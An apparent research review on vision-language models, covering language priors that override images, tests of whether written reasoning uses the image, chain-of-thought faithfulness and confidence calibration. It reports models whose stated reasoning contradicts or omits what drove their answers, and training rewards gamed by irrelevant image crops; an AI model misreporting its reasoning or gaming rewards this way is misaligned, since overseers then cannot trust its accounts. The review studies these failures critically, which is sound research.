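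Liu and colleagues call this "seeing but not believing". In one example, a model looked at the right part of a picture of a Logitech product but added the words "nano receiver", which weren't there. They think "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in training text. Other failures, such as refusing to answer although the evidence is present or giving only part of the answer, don't involve a prior in this way.

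"Seeing", however, overstates what attention can show. Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not whether that information is correct or detailed enough. A person can look straight at a number plate and misread it. Similarly, Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but answered "four". The attention map doesn't show whether the model registered five rings and ignored one, or registered only some of them.

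Changing the input is a better test. Liu and colleagues used about 100 examples to find the layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For each new question, they averaged those layers' attention, smoothed the result, and used it to highlight the corresponding region of the image before asking the question again. This consistently improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. The highlighting relies only on the model's own attention, so the model had already located helpful information that it wasn't fully using.

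CounterCount's results are compatible with this finding, although it reports that attention does differ between right and wrong answers. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the altered parts 35% more attention per token when it answered correctly than when it was wrong, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 20% more. A model may always attend to the right region more than to the rest of the image, but still attend to it less when it answers incorrectly.

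Alzahrani and colleagues also directly increased attention to the right region, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models. This figure is optimistic because they tried 12 settings and kept the best for each model. Too little attention to the right region therefore seems to explain only a small part of the errors, unless a better method of increasing it would have a larger effect.

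### Decodable is not the same as usable

Vo and colleagues asked where the model loses the information about the legs. They trained linear probes at three stages of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model whose language part has half a billion parameters, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. For comparison, they also trained probes on pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number.

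| Stage | Mammals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The model answered "four" for nearly every mammal, even though the probe could still separate the two groups at the last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge.

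The prior may explain the additional failure on mammals, but it can't explain the whole gap between the probe and the model. No prior favours four rectangles over five, and the probe on the last layer is always right about the rectangles, yet the model gets only 65.5% of them right. So a model can carry information that it can't turn into an answer, even when no prior interferes.

The probe was also trained separately, on 5,598 labelled pictures, so its success shows only that the information is decodable. The model may still be unable to use it, because the rest of its network may have no way to convert this pattern of activations into the word "five". The probe might also have used something other than legs. If only the five-legged mammals went through a second round of image editing, the probe could separate the groups by traces of the editing alone.

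To show that a model could use the information, researchers need to change its answer without training it. The demonstrations, the blocked tokens and the highlighting all do this, as does steering, though the reservation about the two questions still applies. These interventions are evidence that a dominant prior causes some of the errors. The results on high counts and rectangles suggest that other errors come from a missing skill. The share of errors from each cause will depend on the model and the task, so a single percentage for all VLMs would mean little.

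### When the prior is right

Priors also prevent errors. Suppose a photograph of a dog is dark or blurred, with one leg hidden behind another, and the picture alone makes three legs twice as likely as four. If one dog in 200 has lost a leg, the prior odds of 199 to 1 outweigh the picture, and the chance that the dog has four legs is still about 99%. A viewer who ignored the prior would usually be wrong about such pictures.

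If a sharp picture provides 10,000-to-1 evidence for three legs over four, the same prior still leaves a 98% chance of three legs. The models therefore err by giving the prior too much weight when the picture is clear, as it was in these tests, rather than by having a prior at all.

People also seem to rely on priors when they can't see well. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people normal and altered animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds:

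| Viewing time | Correct, normal animals | Correct, altered animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 93% | 50% |
| 0.5 seconds | 99% | 70% |
| 1 second | 98% | 83% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 94% |

With only 0.2 seconds, people got half of the altered animals right, and 34% of their answers gave the usual number. They were nearly always right about normal animals, probably because they relied on the prior when they had no time to count. With two seconds, only 5% of their answers gave the usual number, so people relied less on the prior as the evidence improved. The models had no such time limit but still gave the usual number for 94% of the altered animals.

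Tests with altered images can't show how often priors help, because they include only cases where the prior is wrong. We can infer little about a model's errors on ordinary photographs from a low score on five-legged dogs, because such dogs hardly ever appear in those photographs.

In the results from Wang and colleagues, 16 demonstrations raised Qwen3-VL 235B's leg-counting accuracy by 29.4 points on counterfactual images but lowered it by 6.3 points on usual ones. These figures suggest that relying less on the prior would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the images were unusual. The threshold for the 32-billion-parameter version is nearly the same. Even below that threshold, someone who needs to find the rare injured animal might accept the extra errors on healthy ones. On the other four tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose slightly on the usual images as well,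 so there was no such trade-off.

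## Whether written reasoning uses the image

When Vo, Dang and colleagues told models to double-check their answers about altered pictures, accuracy rose by only 2.7 points. Many VLMs also write sentences like "let me look at the figure again" without being prompted. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the model then uses the image. Researchers have tested this by swapping the image partway through the reasoning, comparing each statement in the reasoning with the image, and replacing the pictures that some models add to their own reasoning.

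### Swapping the image partway through

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, introduced a test called VisualSwap:

1. A model answers a question about an image, with written reasoning.
2. The researchers replace the image with a very similar one that has a different correct answer. At the end of the model's reasoning, they add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again".
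3. The model continues from there. The software processes the whole input again, so the model has full access to the new image, but its earlier reasoning still describes the old one.

A model that rechecks the image after it changes should answer correctly about as often as it does when given only the new image. In one successful case, a model had written that an angle was 60°, then read the angle as 50° in the new image and corrected its answer to 130°.

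The benchmark has 800 image pairs, 200 from each of four collections of questions about mathematics and university subjects. Shi and colleagues tested 15 open models. Most came in an "instruct" version, trained to follow instructions, and a "thinking" version, trained to reason at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the new image.

| Model | Instruct, new image only | Instruct, after swap | Thinking, new image only | Thinking, after swap |
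|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.5 | 46.6 | 75.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 72.5 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 79.5 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 82.8 | 61.3 | 84.4 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL 28B | 57.0 | 29.0 | 76.0 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 46.3 | 21.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 |

Shi and colleagues report drops of up to 60 points, with the largest for ERNIE's thinking version. However, they calculate the drops from a baseline that matches their figures for the first image, not the new one. With the new image as the baseline, ERNIE's drop is 56.4 points.

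The paper also reports that thinking models are nearly three times as vulnerable as instruct models, but in its table their accuracy drops are between 1.5 times (Kimi-VL) and 2.6 times (Qwen3-VL 32B) as large. Thinking models also had more accuracy to lose, and Kimi-VL's thinking version still did better after the swap than its instruct version. Larger models were no better at catching the swap.

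The claim that models "overwhelmingly" miss the swap fits the thinking versions better than the instruct ones. The instruct version of Qwen3-VL 235B answered correctly for 662 of the first images, and for 444 of those (67%) it also answered correctly after the swap. The thinking version of the 8B model did so for 232 of 606 (38%).

In ordinary use, the image never changes during an answer, so a model can reasonably trust what it has already written. The swap matters because it imitates a misreading, in which the model's text doesn't match the image. These results suggest that if a model's first description of a diagram is wrong, it often won't correct it even when it says it is looking again. The 8B thinking model's mistakes support this. When it was wrong about both images in a pair, it gave the same wrong answer in 98 of 133 cases.

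Five volunteers found the relevant difference in every pair they saw, but they knew there was one to find. In the choice-blindness experiment, people who didn't expect photographs to be swapped noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Missing an unannounced swap therefore doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

### Why a user's request works better

Models did much better when the request to look again came from the user. Shi and colleagues ended the model's reply after its first answer, swapped the image, and added the user message "Check the image again and re-examine." Accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4% for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL 235B and from 36.6% to 67.5% for the 8B thinking version.

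This shows the models could read the new image despite the misleading text before it. But they may have solved the problem from scratch instead of checking their earlier reasoning. For this reason, Jia and Mu avoided asking for the answer in a new turn when they altered steps in text-only reasoning.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In one layer of the 8B thinking model, attention to the image rose from 2.5 to 5.0 on their scale after the model wrote that it would check, and from 1.8 to 6.5 after the user's request. When they doubled the model's attention to the visual tokens without a user request, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention to the image causes part of the failure.

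Attention explains less in the largest model. In one layer of Qwen3-VL 235B's thinking version, attention reached 2.4 after the model's own sentence and 2.9 after the user's request. In another layer, it reached 1.2 in both cases. These differences are small compared with the accuracy gap between 34% and 85%. The user's request must also change how the model weighs the image against its earlier text, or whether it starts again.

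### Checking each statement against the image

VisualSwap tests whether a model revises its reasoning, but not whether that reasoning described the image correctly. Uppaal and colleagues test this visual faithfulness directly. A second VLM, acting as a judge, writes a detailed description of the image, then picks out the reasoning's claims about the image and marks each one as true or false. The share of false claims is the "unfaithful perception rate".

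To check the judges, the researchers had two people label 300 examples. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed closely with them on which steps were claims about the image, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was only 0.69 on whether those claims were true, though Uppaal and colleagues consider that acceptable. Small differences in the rate may therefore come from the judge's errors.

The four models tested each have 7 billion parameters and derive from Qwen2.5-VL. Their accuracy did not reliably indicate how truthfully they described images, since they sometimes answered correctly after a false description and incorrectly after a true one.

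Uppaal and colleagues also tried to correct the false claims. A detector finds the first one, and the model rewrites that step with an instruction to describe what the image shows. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats. These are ThinkLite-VL's results on MMVP, a test of visual perception:

| Detector | False claims about the image | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
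| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

With Claude as the detector, the correction removed about four fifths of the false claims but raised accuracy by only 4.7 points. With Qwen as the detector, it removed nearly as many, but accuracy fell. Most of ThinkLite-VL's wrong answers on this test therefore seem to be caused by something other than false claims, such as leaving out the detail that mattered.

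ThinkLite-VL was also poor at finding its own false claims, which suggests limited self-knowledge. But Claude's success at detecting false claims may be overstated, because another Claude model judged the results.

This method can show that a description is false, but not that the model used the description to reach its answer. A model could describe every object in a photograph correctly and still base its answer on prior expectations rather than the photograph.

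### Replacing the pictures inside the reasoning

Some models add pictures to their reasoning. They use a tool to enlarge part of the image, and the enlarged crop joins the text as a further step. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether these crops affect the answer. (They are a different team from the one behind *Seeing but Not Believing*.)

They replaced each crop with a different part of the image that barely overlapped it, and left the text unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. They measured how much accuracy changed in each test.

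They also used GPT-4o to judge the original crops on two measures:

- **Relevance:** whether the crops support the model's answer.
- **Sufficiency:** whether GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops alone.

The table shows results on V\* Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large images. The last row is for a model that Liu and colleagues trained to choose better crops.

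| Model | Change in accuracy, wrong text | Change in accuracy, wrong crops | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 points | −1.05 points | 50% | 59% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 points | −1.64 points | 26% | 41% |
| With the new training | −17.80 points | −3.66 points | 61% | 76% |

Wrong crops had no statistically significant effect on DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner on this benchmark or two others. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the visual evidence in their reasoning.

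That conclusion holds for the crops but not for the image as a whole. The models still had the original image, so they could answer from it whatever the crop showed. Many of the original crops were also useless, and replacing one useless crop with another should make no difference. The text after each replaced crop still described the original crop, so if it said that a mug was green, the model could repeat that.

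The two kinds of alteration also differ in strength, because a mistake in the text may suggest a particular wrong answer and a random piece of background usually doesn't. A crop of the same mug in red would be a fairer test, because the experimenter would know which answer to expect. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) recommends this kind of design for reasoning in general and counts how often the answer changes to the expected one. VisualSwap has the same advantage, since each new image has its own correct answer.

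### Rewarding useful crops

Liu and colleagues blame the way these models learned to use crops. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. Earlier rewards encouraged models to include crops but didn't check whether the crops showed anything useful. A model could therefore earn the reward by enlarging an irrelevant corner of the image and answering from its written reasoning.

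Their alternative adds a term for the crops:

reward = accuracy + format + α × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality is the average number of visual tokens in the crops across several attempts at the question, divided by the number in this attempt. If the average is 600 and one attempt uses 300, that attempt's minimality is 2. The weight α sets how much the crops count. Because the two terms are multiplied, small crops add nothing unless they are also sufficient. Without the minimality term, the model learned to select very large regions, sometimes the entire image.

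The new training clearly produced better crops on V\* Bench, but it is less clear that the model relies on them more relative to the text. Wrong crops affected the trained model roughly twice as much as they affected Pixel-Reasoner, but so did wrong text. On one of the other benchmarks, wrong crops still made almost no difference to the trained model (0.63 points). Liu and colleagues also found that more faithful crops did not consistently come with higher accuracy, though they argue that such crops are still valuable when someone has to inspect the evidence for an answer.

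### Does longer reasoning weaken the image's influence?

If models trust their own text more than the image, writing more text could make the problem worse. Shi and colleagues tested this by keeping only part of the reasoning before they swapped the image. On geometry questions from MathVerse, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored as follows:

| Share of earlier reasoning kept | Correct answers |
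|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% |
| 25% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 39.0% |
| 75% | 27.0% |
| 100% | 22.5% |

Length may not be the cause, however, because longer excerpts also contain more statements about the old image, and the full text contains the old answer. A single early line such as "the angle is 60°" could cause most of the effect. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would show whether length alone produces it.

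*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that eight reasoning models hallucinated more than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from on all five perception benchmarks tested. This was true at both 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the paper attributes the difference to the reasoning approach rather than model size. But the reasoning models also had further training on other data, which could have weakened their perception regardless of how much reasoning they wrote.

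A later comparison had more mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were derived from, on five sets of questions, mostly about spatial relations. The reasoning models scored lower in 17 of the 25 comparisons and higher in eight.

Zhao and colleagues also made the models skip their reasoning by putting an empty remark in its place. If reasoning itself drew the models away from the image, skipping it should have helped. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The change was under 2.3 points in all but two cases, both improvements of more than 5 points on questions that require several steps. So for these spatial questions, the written reasoning usually made little difference to accuracy. In the altered-animal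 tests, accuracy first rose and then fell as reasoning got longer.

The evidence is therefore stronger that models stick to what they have already written than that length by itself makes them neglect the image.

### When the answer contradicts the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues also examined whether a model's answer matches the conclusion of its own reasoning. They call this faithfulness, but make clear that it doesn't show what caused the answer. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the two. Two other judges agreed with it in 89 to 94% of cases, depending on the question set.

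Researchers started some of the models' reasoning with a false statement, for example about which side of an object faces the camera. In other cases, they put a false caption before the question. Both changes usually lowered accuracy, but some models still gave many correct answers when their reasoning began with a false statement. Their written reasoning often supported that statement even though their answer contradicted it.

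In these cases, the answer probably came from the image, not the text. That is good for accuracy, but anyone reading the reasoning would get a false account of how the model reached its answer. The models that best resisted the false statements were also the most inconsistent, even on questions without misleading text.

Four commercial models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent and less easily misled than the open models, but they still had trouble when the text and image disagreed. One reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. The comparison is inexact because Zhao and colleagues couldn't write the beginning of a commercial model's reasoning. They could only instruct the model to start from the false statement, and a model may be less likely to accept a statement it is given in an instruction than one that appears in its own reasoning.

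### Training for the right answer

To see how the inconsistency develops, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning and tested it at intervals. The training questions included about 32,000 on spatial relations and 15,000 on counting. Some versions also included 2,100 geometry problems. A response earned 0.1 for following the required format and 1 if the answer was also correct.

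Accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning generally became less consistent with the answers, even on ordinary questions. This may be because the reward depends on the answer, so a model isn't penalized when its reasoning supports a different one. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in rewards that count image crops without checking them.

Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added true or false captions and opening statements to 40% of the training questions. The model became much better at resisting false captions, but its reasoning and answers still became less consistent with each other. Second, they rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning supported it, which kept the two consistent. When they combined the remedies, however, the model learned to follow the true captions and statements, which easily earned the full reward, instead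 of learning to tell true ones from false ones.

Results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data, so the size of the decline is uncertain. A reward for consistency can make the text match the answer without making the text accurate about the image, so it would not replace the checks that Uppaal and colleagues propose.

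### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can match both the image and the answer and still omit something that influenced the model. According to Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi's *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), VLMs mention biases in the image less often than biases in the text. This could mean models have less access to what influenced them visually, though an explicit sentence is also easier to mention than a visual pattern.

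Experiments with text-only models suggest that the form of an influence affects whether a model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints towards an answer other than their first choice. Some hints gave a Stanford professor's opinion, some were hidden in metadata, and some marked an option with black squares. When the models followed a hint, they failed to mention it at least 80% of the time, and they almost never mentioned the metadata or the squares.

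Zaman and Srivastava tested whether such reasoning is merely incomplete by sampling many responses to each question and checking whether any mentioned the hint. Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference to whether the models mentioned the metadata or the squares.

A model can therefore sometimes disclose an influence it usually omits, but this is little help to someone who reads only one response. If biases in images behave more like black squares than like a professor's opinion, more attempts might not reveal them either.

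### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

More generally, tests of faithfulness may not measure faithfulness. To check such a test, researchers would need to know how the model reached its answer, and they usually don't. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats existing measures as proxies and acknowledges that there is no "gold metric" to check them against.

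The proxies can also rank models differently for faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests. In one, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether the answer it gave without written reasoning changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the responses they could evaluate passed the forgetting test. Gemma did better than Llama on the ellipsis test but worse on the forgetting test.

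This objection most weakens the finding about biases in images, because a model that doesn't mention an influence may still have relied on the reasons it gave. It also limits what Liu and colleagues can conclude. A crop that doesn't affect the answer was unnecessary, but the model's written reasons could still be the real ones. Zhao and colleagues' results remain good evidence of inconsistency, though not of what caused the answers.

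The objection matters less for Uppaal and colleagues' work, because anyone can compare a description with the picture without knowing how the model works. VisualSwap's main result doesn't depend on a measure of faithfulness either. The models said they would check the image, which had been changed, but they often gave the old answer.

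## Confidence in a single answer

If a model's confidence scores are reliable, users can accept the answers with high scores and check the others. Using a score is quicker than checking the model's written reasoning against the image, and that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Researchers get confidence scores in three main ways, which can give very different figures for the same answer.

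### Three kinds of score

The simplest way to get verbalised confidence is to ask the model for a percentage. In a variant, a researcher asks the model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities it assigns to the two replies:

self-report = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2 has a self-report score of 0.75.

Researchers can calculate the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.72. Multiplying lowers the score of long answers, so some researchers average the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.85 here. Both methods need access to the token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

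A researcher can measure agreement by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and calculating the share of replies that match the most common one. If seven out of ten replies are "four", the score is 0.7. This works with any model, but ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one.

### Good calibration without useful ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

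ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A perfect score is 0. This invented example has 100 answers in three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
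| Middle | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.125. Suppose a second model gets the same number of answers right, 64, but assigns 64% confidence to every answer. All its answers are in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence scores can't help anyone decide which answers to check, because they are all the same.

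AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ability to rank. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5. The first model has 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the right answer scores higher in 1,292 pairs and ties in 700, so the AUROC is (1,292 + 350) / 2,304, or 0.71. The second model's AUROC is 0.5.

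A model can also rank its answers well and be badly calibrated. If 64% of its answers are right, and it assigns 20% confidence to each of those and 10% to each wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is about 0.55.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes a real model much like the second one. Qwen2-VL-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, identified the food in 99 of 100 clear photographs and stated about 90% confidence almost every time. Its ECE was only 0.09, but its AUROC was 0.49. An AUROC based on one wrong answer means little by itself, but nearly constant confidence can't rank answers well.

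### Stated confidence across models and inputs

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the ECE of verbalised confidence in ten models. The table gives the results for seven of them on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, and on IsoBench, which presents the same problem as an image or as text, for example as a graph or as its equation.

| Model | MathVista accuracy | MathVista ECE | IsoBench ECE, image | IsoBench ECE, text |
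|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50.0% | 0.242 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 48.5% | 0.388 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 46.7% | 0.474 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.9% | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.9% | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 46.7% | 0.475 | 0.462 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | 42.6% | 0.482 | 0.411 | 0.372 |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident. o3 and o4-mini, the only two that use the image as part of their reasoning, were the best calibrated. Xuan and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning improves calibration. But both models come from OpenAI and may differ from the others in size and training, so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning caused the improvement.

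By the formula, a model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. On a video benchmark, o3 got 74.6% of the perception questions right with an ECE of 0.073, and 41.7% of the harder "adaptation" questions right with an ECE of 0.092. Its average confidence was at least 67% on the first set and at most 51% on the second, so it stated lower confidence on the harder questions.

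GPT-4.1 was apparently about equally confident on six sets of questions, although its accuracy on them ranged from 41% to 75%. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), which is 96 or 97% on each set.

Most models were worse calibrated when a problem came as an image. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. But the models make fewer errors on the text versions, and a model that always reports near-certainty has an ECE close to its error rate. The gap may therefore arise because models read graphs badly, rather than because they are worse at judging their answers about images.

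### Comparing the three scores

In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) compared all three kinds of score on questions from three datasets. They reduced each score to a judgement of "confident" or "not confident". For verbalised confidence, the models stated this judgement directly. The other two scores needed a cut-off, which the researchers chose using separate questions. The table shows how often a model was either confident and right or not confident and wrong.

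| Model | Dataset | Verbalised | Answer probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dyn-VQA | 76.2% | 79.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Visual7W | 58.4% | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MMMU Pro | 49.1% | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dyn-VQA | 53.4% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Visual7W | 41.4% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MMMU Pro | 25.1% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | Dyn-VQA | 65.3% | 79.3% | 80.3% |
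| DeepSeek-VL2 | Visual7W | 28.2% | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | MMMU Pro | 27.3% | 53.5% | 60.0% |

Verbalised confidence did worse than answer probability in all nine comparisons and worse than agreement in seven. Part of the difference comes from the cut-off. When Ding and colleagues asked for a numerical probability and chose a cut-off for that too, LLaVA's result on MMMU Pro rose from 25.1% to 60.9%. Answer probability still did better in all nine comparisons.

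A model that is usually wrong can score well in this table by never being confident, so a high percentage doesn't always mean that a confidence score is informative. When the researchers replied "I don't think your answer is right", LLaVA rejected every answer it had given. Those rejections were correct in about 90% of cases on Dyn-VQA and 68% on MMMU Pro, roughly as often as the agreement score was. The agreement score was clearly better only on Visual7W, where rejecting every answer was correct in 58% of cases.

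Asking a model about its confidence in a second turn, after it had answered, made overconfidence worse. On Dyn-VQA, the share of Qwen's answers that were wrong but rated certain rose from 13.5% to 67.1%. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier answer misleads it into approving what it said.

They also compared the VLMs with the text-only models they were built from, using matching questions with and without images. The VLMs answered less accurately but were also less confident, so their judgements matched their results more often. Xuan and colleagues found higher calibration errors on images, but they gave the same model both kinds of input and measured the size of the confidence figure instead of a yes-or-no judgement.

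### How reasoning inflates answer probability

Many current models reason before they answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested how this affects confidence scores by comparing four open models with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They discard answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and track the error rate among the rest. PRR is the improvement over discarding answers at random, divided by the improvement that a perfect ranking would give. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one that is worse than random scores below 0. Like AUROC, PRR measures ranking and not calibration.

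These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, without reasoning and then with it:

| Test | Accuracy | PRR, answer probability | PRR, yes/no self-report | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
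| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

Reasoning made answer probability a worse guide to correctness in all 16 combinations of model and test, even where it raised accuracy. Reasoning made agreement a better guide for all four models on the first three tests, but a worse one for all four on Oxford Pets, a test of pure recognition.

A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason without being asked had the same problem. On MathVista, its answer probability had a PRR of 0.011, which made it almost useless as a confidence score, while agreement had a PRR of 0.767. Its self-report scores were also worse than the ordinary version's on all four tests.

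Welch and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it states the final one. In their example, a model measures a 2-inch object as 3 inches long. As the reasoning moves towards "3", the probability of that answer rises above what it was without reasoning. The final probability mostly reflects how well the answer fits the preceding text. Similarly, models in the image-swap experiment often kept the answer their earlier text supported after the picture had changed.

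The more often an answer appeared in the reasoning, the higher the probability the model assigned it, even among wrong answers. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the inflated confidence, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

To test this explanation directly, Welch and colleagues took about 3,900 OK-VQA replies from Qwen3-VL-8B whose reasoning contained the answer. They hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 they report for answers given without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

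This is good evidence that writing the answer early inflates its probability. It is less clear how much of the problem this explains in mathematics, where hiding random tokens also made the ranking much worse, perhaps because the calculation depended on them.

Agreement between samples avoids this inflation because each sample has its own reasoning, which can lead to a different answer. However, agreement measures whether answers are stable, not whether they are correct. A model with a strong prior that dogs have four legs could answer "four" every time it is shown a five-legged dog and get a perfect agreement score. None of the four tests was designed to detect this, so it would be useful to add counterfactual images.

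### Small models and poor photographs

Ferdous's results fit this account, because his prompts asked only for an answer and a confidence figure. He altered 100 food photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity, and gave the model four possible answers for each photograph. For Qwen2-VL-2B, he compared stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens.

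He emphasises four conditions in which the confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap. But in at least three of them the model made only one mistake, so the AUROC depends entirely on where that single answer ranks. These conditions have more errors:

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
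| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Answer probability ranks better in each of the first five rows, and in three of them the intervals don't overlap. These rows support Ferdous's claim better than the conditions he emphasises do, although the numbers of errors are still small.

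In severe low light, the model was right only 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Its average stated confidence was just 3 points lower than on clear photographs, and its average answer probability 6 points lower. A user who had set a cut-off for accepting answers based on clear photographs would have accepted many wrong answers about dark ones. The model therefore doesn't reliably "know" when it is wrong, despite the paper's title. Its answer probability can help identify occasional errors, but it was little help when most answers were wrong.

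The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts. Its answer probability ranked answers better than chance on average, but often not by enough to rule out luck. Ferdous also warns that his prompt, which included examples, may have led Qwen to report 90% confidence every time.

### Attention and internal activations

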